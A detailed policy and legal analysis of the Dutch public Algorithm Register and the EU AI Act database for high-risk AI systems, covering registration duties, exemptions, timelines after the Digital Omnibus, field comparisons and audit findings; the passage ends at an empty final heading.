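# The Dutch Algorithm Register and the EU Database for High-Risk AI Systems

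## What is the Dutch Algorithm Register, and must public bodies use it?

The Algorithm Register (Algoritmeregister) is a public website on which Dutch government bodies describe the algorithms they use. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, creates an EU database in which public bodies will have to record their use of high-risk AI systems. Every Dutch ministry and municipality therefore needs to know what it must enter in each, and whether the national register will stay separate from the EU database or supply entries to it.

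No Dutch statute requires public bodies to use the national Algorithm Register. Ministries and their agencies have agreed to publish certain kinds of algorithm in it, but that agreement does not cover municipalities, provinces or water boards.

Under the AI Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. The Act sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems. Government systems mostly fall into this category because their use is listed in Annex III, which includes decisions on benefits, recruitment, education and law enforcement. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a municipality buys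 software that ranks job applicants, the software is high-risk because recruitment is on the list. The software company is the provider and the municipality is the deployer. If the municipality's own data team had built the software, the municipality would be both.

"Algorithm" is a much broader term than "AI system". The Dutch government defines it on the register's home page as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically when making calculations to solve a problem or answer a question. A fixed scoring rule that adds up points, for example, is an algorithm but not an AI system. The Dutch register covers algorithms with or without AI, while the EU database covers only AI systems.

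### Origin and launch

The register grew out of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed large sums from them. Officials had used a risk-scoring algorithm to choose which applications to check, and parents could not see how it worked. A parliamentary committee reported on the scandal in December 2020. In 2021 Jesse Klaver, then leader of the GroenLinks party, proposed the motion that led the government to set up a public register.

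Official documents disagree about when the register opened, but December 2022 is the best-supported date. The Interior Ministry gave different dates in two letters with the same title, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). It told parliament on 9 September that the launch was in early 2022, then gave December 2022 in the letter of 18 December. Ministry officials had written "early 2023" in an internal note three months before the first letter, the *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025). December 2022 is the only date that names a month, and it fits the ministry's remark in the second letter that the register had existed for three years. It is also within a few weeks of "early 2023", while "early 2022" looks like a mistake.

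### Categories, exemptions and who decides

The ministry's guidance sorts algorithms into categories A, B and C. Some ministries add a category D for algorithms they may keep out of the register, as the Ministerie van Financiën did in its *Brief van de minister en de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025).

| Category | What belongs in it | What central government has committed to |
|---|---|---|
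| A | AI systems that are high-risk under the AI Act | All registered by the end of 2025, new ones at once |
| B | "Impactful" algorithms, which affect citizens or organisations | A plan from each ministry; risk-selection algorithms by the end of 2026 |
| C | Other algorithms that a body sees reason to publish | Nothing; publication is optional |
| D | Algorithms to which an exemption applies | Full or partial non-publication, with reasons |

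In June 2025, the Tax Administration, Customs and the Benefits office, the services closest to the scandal, had no category A algorithms by the Ministerie van Financiën's count. They placed 84, 48 and 26 algorithms respectively in category B, the last figure after grouping similar ones together. If those classifications hold, the EU database will contain none of these algorithms, and the national register will remain the only public list where a citizen might find them.

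The two main grounds for exemption are criminal investigation and fraud prevention. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid cited the first in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025). Its organisations decide case by case what they can share, and they keep internal records of what they withhold. On fraud, the government warned of "gaming the system" in a letter that the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, received in November 2025. The concern is that would-be fraudsters could learn the risk indicators and adjust to them. A body may then publish the entry without the sensitive indicators, or publish nothing, but it must be able to justify the choice. Visitors to the site cannot tell how many algorithms are missing for these reasons.

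Each public body classifies its own algorithms. The Ministry of General Affairs, the prime minister's department, ran its own impact analyses in 2024 and concluded that it had one impactful algorithm and no high-risk ones. The Interior Ministry helps organisations fill in the register, but it told parliament in December 2025 that each organisation is responsible for the accuracy and completeness of its entries.

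The outcome may be unreliable. In a 2024 study of AI in central government, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that organisations have an incentive to rate their systems as low-risk. According to the summary in DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, some of the systems the court examined would have counted as prohibited under the AI Act, though no organisation had reported one as such. The Dutch data protection authority has found that organisations often mislabel AI systems as algorithms, as MLex reported in *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). A system that its owner does not recognise as AI cannot end up in category A, so this mislabelling alone probably makes the official number of high-risk systems too low.

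### What binds whom

Parliament has promoted the register through motions, which carry political weight in the Netherlands but have no legal force. According to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's summary, the MP Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz asked central government in the 2022–23 session to register new high-risk algorithms, test them against human rights and report each ministry's progress every year. In early 2025, Jesse Six Dijkstra asked every ministry for a letter setting out its plans for category B as well.

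In July 2023, the government promised that the register would be up to date in 2025 and include at least the high-risk algorithms. The state secretary for digitalisation and the ministries then turned this promise into an administrative agreement to register all high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025 and any new ones as soon as they go into use.

Ministries' obligation to publish comes from the agreement, although official language can make it sound like law. In July 2025 the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid counted 32 algorithms in its field and that of the asylum ministry whose publication was "compulsory", 22 of them impactful and 10 high-risk. DataGuidance likewise wrote that all high-risk systems "must be entered" in the register. A ministry that breaks the agreement has to explain itself to parliament, but no regulator can fine it for the missing entry. Municipalities have not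 made this commitment, although many publish anyway.

Parliament had asked in January 2025 whether a statutory duty would be sensible. The state secretary, Eddie van Marum, replied in the September letter that it was "(not yet)" opportune. He said that entries were rising without one, from 675 on 1 January to 1,000, and that public bodies were becoming more aware of their responsibilities, partly because the AI Act had made clearer which uses count as risky. His main hope was supervision. The government's guide to the rules on algorithms, the Algorithm Framework (Algoritmekader), was to become a set of norms that an independent IT auditor could use to check an organisation. The organisation's board would then answer for the audit to its elected council or other governing body, and regulators would base their work on that account.

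In the June note, his officials had argued more bluntly that a statutory duty would slow things down, take a lot of time and money, and require costly supervision. None of this appears in the letter to parliament. The cost argument is not very strong. Van Marum himself wrote that complete and correct registration depends entirely on solid supervision, so somebody has to pay for supervision with or without a statute. The argument about delay is harder to dismiss, because a bill can take years and some organisations would probably wait for the final text before registering anything.

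A new cabinet took office in 2026 and kept the same policy. On 12 June, in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), van Marum's successor Eric van der Burg listed filling the register among existing policies, alongside the auditable Algorithm Framework. A month later, in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), he and his colleague at Economic Affairs repeated that central government would register its risk-selection algorithms, most of them category B, before the end of 2026. Neither letter proposes a statutory duty to register. A study of algorithmic decisions and the general law on administrative procedure, which van der Burg promised parliament for October 2026, could lead to one. Van Marum had expected that work to affect the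 register.

Unless the Dutch parliament legislates first, the first statutory duty to register will come from the AI Act and will cover only high-risk systems. This duty starts in December 2027, as does the compulsory test before first use that Monterie (2026) reported on in *AP waarschuwt*.

### How much is in it

In a study published in October 2024, the Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, of which only 5%, about 22, were in the register. That percentage somewhat overstates the failure to register, because 167 of the systems were still experimental, according to DataGuidance, and not every AI system has to be registered. Most of the 433 systems were built in-house, so the organisations that built them are providers as well as deployers.

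On 18 December 2025, the Interior Ministry counted 1,214 algorithms from 300 organisations in the register, 80% more than at the start of that year. Of these algorithms, 31 were high-risk AI systems, 572 were impactful algorithms and 611 were in category C. Another 200 organisations had an account but no published entry; some were perhaps still working on one, and others may have had nothing relevant to report. A public dashboard on the register's site shows running totals and charts for each layer of government.

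So half of the register consisted of algorithms that nobody had promised to publish, and high-risk systems made up less than 3%. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority, which also coordinates the supervision of algorithms in the Netherlands, has made this mix one of its main complaints. According to its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), dated February and published on 16 March, almost 20% of the algorithms that bodies registered or revised between June and December 2025 were for secure e-mail or for anonymising documents. Only 15% concerned the core municipal tasks of social services and care. The authority did welcome some important additions, such as the police's CATCH and CAS systems and a child protection board system that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend.

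It nevertheless rated progress on registration as "insufficient", the same mark as six months earlier. Many municipalities had still not registered a single algorithm. For central government, it compared the register with an inventory of 370 algorithms that the ministries had made for the AI Act. The register held 199 algorithms from ministries and their agencies in July 2025 and 232 in late November. At that pace, registering the remaining 138 would take another year and a half. The comparison is rough. The true gap could be smaller, because a ministry need not publish everything in its inventory, or larger, because the register also includes algorithms that are not AI.

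The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens blames the lack of a legal duty. It points out that the government announced one in 2022 but has never introduced it. The authority now wants the duty introduced quickly and expects it to improve the number and quality of entries. The figures give this view some support, since central government supplied only about a fifth of all entries at the end of 2025, even though it was the only part of government that had made a firm commitment. But the figures do not show that a statute would have done better, and the total had nearly doubled in a year without one. Van Marum's successor did not take up the authority's call in the two digitalisation letters sent in June and July 2026.

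The total of 31 does not show whether the ministries met their own deadline for high-risk systems, because it covers every layer of government and does not show how many systems went unregistered. The ministries were to account for the target in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025* (2026), central government's annual report on its own operations, which went to parliament on 20 May 2026. Some ministries still had much to do as the deadline approached. In July 2025, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid had published 3 of its 10 high-risk systems and planned to publish the other 7 in the second half of the year.

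A ministry can report full compliance only for the systems it knows about. Central government's internal auditors examined ten national organisations in 2026 and found that five had no procedure for registering algorithms bought from suppliers, as Gemeente.nu reported in *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026). Two of the organisations called this a blind spot. The organisations were also not always sure whether the developer or the user of an algorithm had to register it, and the auditors advised the Interior Ministry to issue clear guidelines on this.

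## What must public bodies enter in the EU database, and from when?

From 2 December 2027, a public body that wants to start using a high-risk AI system from Annex III must first record that use in the EU database. For systems already in use by then, it generally has until 2 August 2030.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, replaced the start date of 2 August 2026 when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, but many websites still give the old date. The Omnibus changed the timetable much more than the duty to register. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces all of the Omnibus's 43 amendments to the AI Act, and none of them rewrites Article 49 (registration), Article 26 (the duties of deployers) or Article 71 (the database).

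### Who registers what

Under Article 49, the provider must register itself and its Annex III system before putting the system on the market or into service. A public authority that wants to use the system must then register itself, select the system in the database and register its use before it starts. Anyone acting on the authority's behalf has the same duty, so the duty still applies when the work is outsourced. Private companies do not have to register their use. If a municipality and a supermarket chain buy the same recruitment software, the database will list only the municipality as a user.

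The provider's entry is the longer one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, reproduces the list of its contents in Annex VIII. The provider gives the system's name, intended purpose and status, the member states where it is available, and a short description of the data it uses and how it works. The provider also supplies the instructions for use, its declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements and, if an outside body has certified the system, the certificate.

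Article 26(8) requires a public body to check that its supplier has registered any high-risk system it plans to use in the EU database. If the body finds that the system is not registered, it may not use it and must tell the provider or distributor. A missing entry can delay a municipality's project, so it makes sense to require registration in the purchase contract.

Read literally, this ban is too broad. Some high-risk systems never enter the EU database, such as AI safety components in lifts, which are high-risk under product safety law, not Annex III. On that reading, a town hall with such a lift would be breaking the rule. The sensible reading is that the ban covers only systems that providers must register there under Article 49, but the text does not state this explicitly.

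A body that builds its own system has to make both entries. The Act counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service, so a ministry whose data team builds a tool for assessing benefit claims is its provider. It registers the tool as provider, with the declaration and the instructions, and then registers its own use as deployer. This will be common in Dutch central government, which built most of its reported AI systems itself. (The Dutch terms for the two roles are *aanbieder* and *gebruiksverantwoordelijke*, as in the European Union's *Verordening (EU) 2024/1689 van het Europees Parlement en de Raad* (2024).)

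A public body can also become a provider without building anything. Under Article 25, it does so if it changes the purpose of an existing system so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The Omnibus strengthened the position of such bodies by requiring the original supplier to give them technical documentation, information about known limitations and, where relevant, access for testing. But the supplier does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Suppliers of general-purpose tools can easily put that in their terms, and the public body would then have to produce the paperwork without their help.

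### What a public deployer enters

Section C of Annex VIII asks the deployer for five things and requires it to keep them up to date:

1. its name, address and contact details;
2. the name and contact details of the person who submits the entry on its behalf;
3. the web address of the provider's entry for the system;
4. a summary of the findings of the fundamental rights impact assessment;
5. a summary of the data protection impact assessment, where the body has to carry one out.

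The deployer's entry links to the provider's description of the system instead of giving its own, and it has no separate field for what the body uses the system for. A citizen who wants to know how a particular municipality uses a product will have to look in the two summaries. Annex VIII sets no minimum length for these, so their value will depend on how much each body chooses to write.

Article 27 requires the fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of an Annex III system. The deployer describes:

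- the work process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how staff will oversee the system;
- what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

The deployer then sends the results to the supervisory authority on a European template. In similar cases it may rely on its own earlier assessment or one by the provider, which should spare municipalities some work when they buy the same product. If any of the six elements changes later, the deployer has to update the information.

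More organisations must make this assessment than must register. Article 27 applies to bodies governed by public law and to private organisations that provide public services. Monterie gives public transport and care companies as examples. The article also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The duty to register use applies only to public authorities, EU institutions and those acting on their behalf. A private care company will therefore report its assessment to the supervisor, but no summary will appear in the database. It is less clear whether publicly funded organisations such as universities must register, because the Act does not define "public authority".

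The data protection impact assessment is an older duty under EU privacy law for organisations that plan to process personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. It overlaps with the Article 27 assessment, and the Omnibus allows a deployer to refer to it or copy parts of it where it already covers what Article 27 requires. The deployer must still enter a summary of each assessment in the database.

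In August 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged public bodies to start practising the fundamental rights assessment. According to Monterie, it also set up a pilot in which participants could try the European template and get feedback. Practising is probably a good idea even for bodies with few high-risk systems, since they cannot complete their database entry until they have done the assessment.

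### Systems that the provider judges not to be high-risk

A system on the Annex III list is not always high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that sorts incoming job applications by date might qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must still register itself and the system in the EU database before putting the system on the market or into service.

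In November 2025, the European Commission proposed abolishing this registration. Providers would have kept a written assessment and shown it to the authorities on request, but the public would not have known that these systems existed. Parliament and the Council kept the registration but shortened the form. Recital 22 of the Omnibus calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but says that the requirements should be more proportionate.

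The shorter form omits the provider's summary of why it considers the system not to be high-risk and the list of member states where the system is available. The provider still gives its contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition in Article 6(3) on which it relies. Visitors will see which exemption a provider has claimed, but not its reasons or whether the system is available in the Netherlands. The provider must still document its reasoning, and the authorities can ask for it.

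This matters for public bodies because deployers have to register only their use of high-risk systems. If a supplier correctly relies on Article 6(3), the municipality that buys its product has nothing to register, and the supplier's short entry is the only record in the database. If the supplier is wrong, the municipality's use is also missing, although it should be registered. The Court of Audit found an incentive to underrate risk, so keeping the supplier's registration was the better choice. But dropping the reasons from the entry makes it much harder for outsiders to spot a mistake.

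### Exceptions for police, migration and critical infrastructure

Some entries go into a secure, non-public section of the database. Article 49(4) reserves this section for Annex III biometric, law enforcement and migration systems when they are used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise AI in those fields have access. For example, a system that helps the immigration service examine asylum applications belongs there, while an emotion recognition system at a municipal service desk, if lawful, belongs in the public section.

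Entries in the secure section are also shorter. Providers leave out the description of the data and the operating logic, any certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. A police force or immigration service gives its contact details and the link to the provider's entry, but not the two summaries. It must still carry out the fundamental rights assessment and report the results to the supervisor, because Article 27 has no exception for law enforcement.

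Article 26(8) forbids police forces to use an unregistered system, but they do not have access to the secure section. They will presumably have to ask the supplier for proof of registration.

The exception can cover bodies other than the police, because the Act's definition of a law enforcement authority includes other bodies with statutory powers to investigate or prosecute crimes. It does not cover ordinary checks on benefits. AI systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, or whether to reduce or reclaim them, have their own entry in Annex III and belong in the public section, since Article 49 makes no exception for fraud prevention.

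Critical infrastructure systems, meaning AI safety components used in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, have a separate rule. Article 49(5) requires them to be registered "at national level" instead of in the EU database. It does not specify who must register them, what they must enter or whether the public may see the entries, so a municipality or other public body that uses such a system cannot tell from the Act what it will have to do. Article 27 also exempts these systems from the fundamental rights assessment.

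### When the duties start

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 49 formally applies, in all likelihood without practical effect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including the ban on unregistered systems and the fundamental rights assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |
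| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for older AI components of large EU databases such as the Schengen Information System |

On the wording of Article 113 of the AI Act, the registration duty in Article 49 began on 2 August 2026. That is still the Act's general start date, subject to listed exceptions. The Omnibus added an exception for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, the chapter on high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were late (recital 40). Those sections include Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, and Articles 26 and 27. Article 49 is in Section 5 of the same chapter, and no exception covers it.

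The registration duty in Article 49 almost certainly has no effect yet. Article 6 classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk, and it does not apply to them until 2 December 2027. Until then, providers and public bodies have nothing to register as high-risk, and no provider needs to claim the exemption in Article 6(3). The database entry also depends on the postponed rules. A provider has to declare that its system meets requirements that do not yet apply, and a deployer has to summarise an assessment that nobody yet has to make. Article 49 could be read as applying already, because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list exists, but an obligation to register in 2026 would defeat the purpose of the delay.

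Law firms' summaries fit this reading. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* accurately describes the postponement as covering "the bulk" of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* ties it to Sections 1 to 3. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the rules whose enforcement began on that date as prohibited practices, general-purpose AI models, transparency and AI literacy, but not registration. Still, neither Article 113 nor recital 40 specifically addresses Article 49, so a short official clarification would help.

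Public bodies can use the time to work out which of their systems are high-risk. The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's task of issuing guidelines on this, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) have been available since 19 May 2026. A body that wants to launch a new system in December 2027 will first need its supplier's entry and its own assessments and registration in place.

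### Systems already in use

Under the transitional rule in Article 111(2), the high-risk rules generally apply to older systems only if their design changes significantly after the cut-off date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus rewrote Article 111(2) but kept the 2030 date. *AI Act update*, by Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, also lists it as the final deadline. Because the main start date moved later, the transition period for public bodies shrank from four years to two years and eight months.

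Article 111(2) defines the cut-off date badly. It now refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", but different parts of that chapter apply from different dates. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* interprets the cut-off as moving with the new deadlines, which would make it 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Recital 39 supports this because it refers to systems that were on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply. On that reading, a municipality that starts using a system in November 2027 has until August 2030 to register it, while one that starts using a new product a month later must register it before use. Some bodies may well hurry their launches to get the later deadline.

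The same recital widens the transition further, because eligibility depends on when the first unit of a given type and model came onto the market or into service, not when a particular customer bought it. If a supplier sold its first copy in 2026 and has not significantly changed the design since, a municipality could apparently buy the product in 2029 and use it unregistered until August 2030. The recital is mainly about providers, so relying on this without legal advice would be risky for a municipality. A significant design change ends the transition early and brings the provider under the full set of rules.

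It is also uncertain what bodies will have to enter for older systems. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights assessment for the first use of a system, and these systems have long been in use. A body could therefore argue that it never has to make the assessment and can leave the summary of it blank. But carrying out the assessment is safer, because Article 111(2) requires deployers to comply with the Act's obligations by 2030 and is meant to bring older government systems up to the same standard as newer ones.

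Most of the high-risk systems in the Dutch register are presumably already in use. Unless their design changes significantly, they need not appear in the EU database before August 2030.

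## How far do the two registers ask for the same information?

The overlap is small. Both registers cover high-risk AI systems, but a Dutch entry describes how a public body uses an algorithm, while most of the description in the EU database is about the product and comes from the provider. A public body can reuse parts of its Dutch text, mainly in the two summaries that deployers must submit to the EU database.

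| | Algorithm Register | EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Algorithms with or without AI | High-risk AI systems from Annex III, plus listed systems that the provider judges not to be high-risk |
| Who registers | The public body that uses the algorithm | The provider for the system, the public deployer for its use |
| Legal force | Administrative agreement for ministries, voluntary for others | Legal duty |
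| Timing | High-risk systems as soon as they go into use | Before market launch or first use, from 2 December 2027; later for older systems |
| Content | Purpose, pros and cons, oversight, legal basis, data, technical working | Product details and documents from the provider; two summaries from the deployer |
| Language | Dutch, with automatic English translation | No language prescribed in Articles 49 and 71 or Annex VIII; trial version in English |
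| Intended readers | Citizens, organisations and the media | The Commission, national authorities and the public |
| Confidentiality | The body may shorten or withhold an entry | Secure section for certain police, migration and border systems |

The Dutch Algorithm Register is meant to let citizens, organisations and journalists check whether the government follows the rules, according to the register's page about its purpose. The EU database should also make the work of the Commission and the member states easier, as well as increase transparency towards the public, according to the AI Act's preamble (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 131*). Under the recital, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, private deployers may register voluntarily, although Article 71 mentions only public deployers.

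The EU database will fall far short of covering all AI systems deployed in the EU, because most AI is not high-risk and private companies do not have to register their use. The European Commission already has a trial version online, and its welcome page, *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, describes the database as offering "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU".

### Which algorithms belong in both

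The registers overlap mainly in category A, the Dutch class for high-risk AI systems. Most algorithms in categories B and C do not belong in the EU database. The health inspectorate, for example, has a category B entry for a decision tree made of business rules, which helps it prioritise new care providers for supervision. *Handreiking inventarisatie, identificatie en classificatie AI-systemen* (van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues, 2025), central government's guide to identifying AI systems, states that software that only follows rules written by people is not AI under the Act.

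This holds even where a mistake would be very serious. Another category B algorithm in the Algorithm Register calculates when a person's sentences end, so that the prison service releases them on time. An error could keep someone locked up too long. But if the algorithm only applies fixed rules, as seems likely, it will not appear in the EU database. The database also excludes AI that is not used for any purpose listed in Annex III, such as a category C system that subtitles recordings of council meetings in Dutch and Frisian.

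The one exception is the short entry for listed systems that the provider judges not to be high-risk. A Dutch user would put such a system in category B or C, and a municipality that had built it would itself have to make the short entry.

Category A is also slightly too broad for all its entries to be copied across. It includes high-risk AI in regulated products, which the EU database does not cover, and AI safety components in critical infrastructure, which the Act requires providers to register nationally. On the trial version's help page, *Frequently Asked Questions*, the European Commission simply tells providers of infrastructure systems to contact their national authorities.

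Some entries in category A probably do not belong there. In July 2025, the register listed one tool for anonymising documents as a high-risk AI system and another, with a very similar description, under "other algorithms". Annex III does not mention anonymising documents. Category A also included two tools for targeting checks on bars or on companies' compliance with environmental law, which Annex III does not mention either. All three category A entries were edited within about a minute of each other, so they may come from a single cautious organisation. Even so, public bodies will have to recheck each classification before they register anything in the EU database.

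The rules on confidentiality also differ. The police have published entries on their CATCH and CAS systems in the Dutch register. If those systems count as high-risk law enforcement systems, their EU entries will be in the secure section, which the public cannot see. The reverse can happen with benefits. A municipality may keep a fraud-related tool out of the Dutch register so that applicants cannot learn the risk indicators. If the tool is an AI system that helps decide who is eligible for benefits, the municipality must still register its use in the public part of the EU database. The municipality would not have to list the indicators there, but the provider would have to publish a basic description of the data and the operating logic.

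### How the fields match

The table compares the fields in the Dutch Publication Standard with those in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. The Dutch fields are taken mainly from a consultation version of the standard by MinBZK (the Interior Ministry).

| Dutch field | Deployer's EU entry | Provider's EU entry | Can the body reuse its text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation and contact details | Yes, plus the person who submits the entry | The provider's own details | Yes |
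| Purpose and impact | Only in the fundamental rights summary | Intended purpose of the product | After rewriting |
| Considerations | No field | No field | No, Dutch register only |
| Human intervention | Fundamental rights summary | No separate field | Yes, if detailed enough |
| Risk management | Fundamental rights summary | No field | After rewriting, by affected group |
| Legal basis | No field | No field | No, Dutch register only |
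| Impact assessments | Summaries of both assessments | No field | Only if the entry gives findings |
| Data and technical working | No separate field | Basic description of data and operating logic | Only if the body is also the provider |
| Supplier | Link to the provider's entry | Provider's name and address | The link replaces it |
| Source code | No field | Optional link to more information | Only if the body is also the provider |
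| No equivalent | None | Declaration of conformity, instructions for use, any certificate, member states | EU database only |

"Purpose" means different things in the two registers. In the EU database, the provider describes what the product is for, wherever customers use it. In the English definitions that MinBZK wrote for a software project, the Dutch field covers the system's purpose and its impact on citizens and companies, and "considerations" are the pros and cons of using the system. The EU database has no field for these pros and cons, or for the law that allows the body to use the system. Someone who wants to challenge a decision will probably find the legal basis more useful than a declaration of conformity.

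For impact assessments, the registers differ mostly in the level of detail. The EU database requires the findings, while the Dutch fields let a body name the assessments it has done, link to them and add an explanation. For example, the summary line of the Dutch entry on prison sentences reads "DPIA, IAMA", which names the data protection assessment and the Dutch human rights assessment without giving their findings.

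A good human rights assessment could supply most of the text for both registers. The second version of the Dutch model, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), covers in turn why the body wants the algorithm, including its goals and legal basis; the algorithm and its data, including accuracy and bias; and use in practice, including human oversight and impact. A body that has completed the assessment would still need to check that it covers everything in Article 27 and report the results on the European template.

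The Dutch register also shows whether a body is using an algorithm or still developing it. Annex VIII has no such field for deployers. The trial version of the EU database shows a status for each use, but it appears to copy the provider's status for the product. Six systems appear in the first 15 results of both the European Commission's *Deployments* and its *High-risk AI systems*, with the same status in each. The entries are evidently test data (one lists a Stockholm border agency as using an education product called VisionAI 3000), and the design may change. If it does not, visitors will see that a product is on the market, but not whether their municipality has stopped using it.

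### A benefits tool in both registers

A hypothetical municipality buys software in January 2028 to help it assess applications for social assistance. The software was trained on past cases to recommend approval, refusal or further review, and an official makes the decision. Annex III covers assessing eligibility for benefits, and the supplier cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption because the software profiles applicants.

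1. The supplier registers itself and the software in the EU database. It describes the purpose, the data (income and household composition, for instance) and the operating logic, and uploads the instructions and the declaration of conformity.
2. The municipality checks that this entry exists and carries out the fundamental rights and data protection assessments.
3. The municipality registers itself in the EU database, selects the software and enters its contact details, the link to the supplier's entry and the two summaries.
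4. If it chooses to, the municipality also publishes a category A entry in the Dutch register.

For the Dutch entry, the municipality can reuse much of the supplier's public text on the data and how the software works, though it may have to translate it and remove the jargon. It can take the risks and oversight arrangements from its own fundamental rights assessment. It has to add the legal basis, chiefly the Participation Act (the Dutch law on social assistance), and the arguments for and against using the software. The EU database does not require either.

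Copying in the other direction, from the Dutch entry to the assessment, works less well. The Dutch entry may state only that an official takes the final decision, whereas in the assessment the municipality must describe how its staff will oversee the system. It might explain, for example, when they can depart from a recommendation and who checks whether they ever do.

If the municipality's own data team built the software, the municipality still makes one Dutch entry but needs two in the EU database. As the provider, it has to prove its identity before it can fill in the product entry. The European Commission says the documents required for this vary by member state. As the deployer, the municipality registers its use of the software and links to its own product entry. Reuse is easier than with a purchased product because the data team can write one description of the data and the operating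 logic for both registers.

Filling in the extra form is only a small part of the overall workload, though. By signing the declaration of conformity, the municipality takes responsibility for meeting all the Act's requirements for the system, including risk management, testing and technical documentation.

### What the auditors found

The Auditdienst Rijk, central government's internal audit service, examined 37 Dutch entries from ten national organisations. The government published this study on 23 October 2026, along with a second one on the Algorithm Framework. The Interior Ministry's office for central government IT had requested both. According to Gemeente.nu, the auditors found that organisations almost always filled in the administrative fields properly, but that most of the substantive fields departed from the Publication Standard. The field for impact assessments was empty in two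 thirds of the entries. Under "considerations", organisations listed almost only advantages, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

Copying existing entries from the Dutch register into the EU database would save little work. The reliable fields contain names and contact details, which an official can retype in minutes. Reuse would save the most time on risks, oversight and assessments, but those fields are less reliable. An empty assessment field may only mean that the organisation did not record its assessment, but someone would still have to find and summarise it.

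The problem with purchased algorithms is more serious. Half of the organisations had no procedure for registering them, so there may be no Dutch entry to reuse. The AI Act settles whether the developer or the user should register a high-risk system by giving each its own entry. The ministry still needs to decide this for all other algorithms, and making the user responsible would fit the register's purpose best. Van Ham and colleagues had already advised organisations in 2025 to record in their internal lists whether they were the developer or the deployer of each system. One organisation in the audit went further and assigned responsibilities separately for each algorithm, which takes more work but makes it clear who is responsible for each entry.

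The sample is too small for precise figures. If the 37 entries were a random sample, the true share of entries with an empty assessment field could be between about 50% and 80%, and the share of entries that outsiders cannot follow between about 20% and 50%. The uncertainty is probably greater, because entries from the same organisation tend to have the same faults. The auditors looked only at national organisations, so the results may not apply to municipalities. The reported figures also do not show category A separately, although it is the group that matters most for the EU database.

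Entries in the Algorithm Register suggest that category A systems also lack assessment information. Of ten entries from July 2025 shown together on the site, seven had an empty assessment field, including all three in category A. Those three systems were still in development, so the assessments may have come later.

The audit of the Algorithm Framework helps explain the weak entries. It covered eight national organisations, including the Tax Administration and the UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits. Six had barely known the framework beforehand, and staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex. Only three could largely show that their algorithm complied with privacy law. An organisation that cannot show this internally will struggle to write a good public summary of its data protection assessment.

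The auditors recommended adding a decision tree that shows which requirements apply to each type of algorithm at each stage, and aligning the framework more closely with the data protection assessment and the AI Act. They also found that the framework concentrates on AI and gives less help with other algorithms, such as automated risk selection. Many of these belong in category B, and the EU database will not cover them. The ministry now wants to improve the framework, although its algorithm team had said in April 2025 that there would be no new version because of the cost, as reported in Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader moet gemeenten helpen bij ai worsteling*.

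### Is double registration wasteful?

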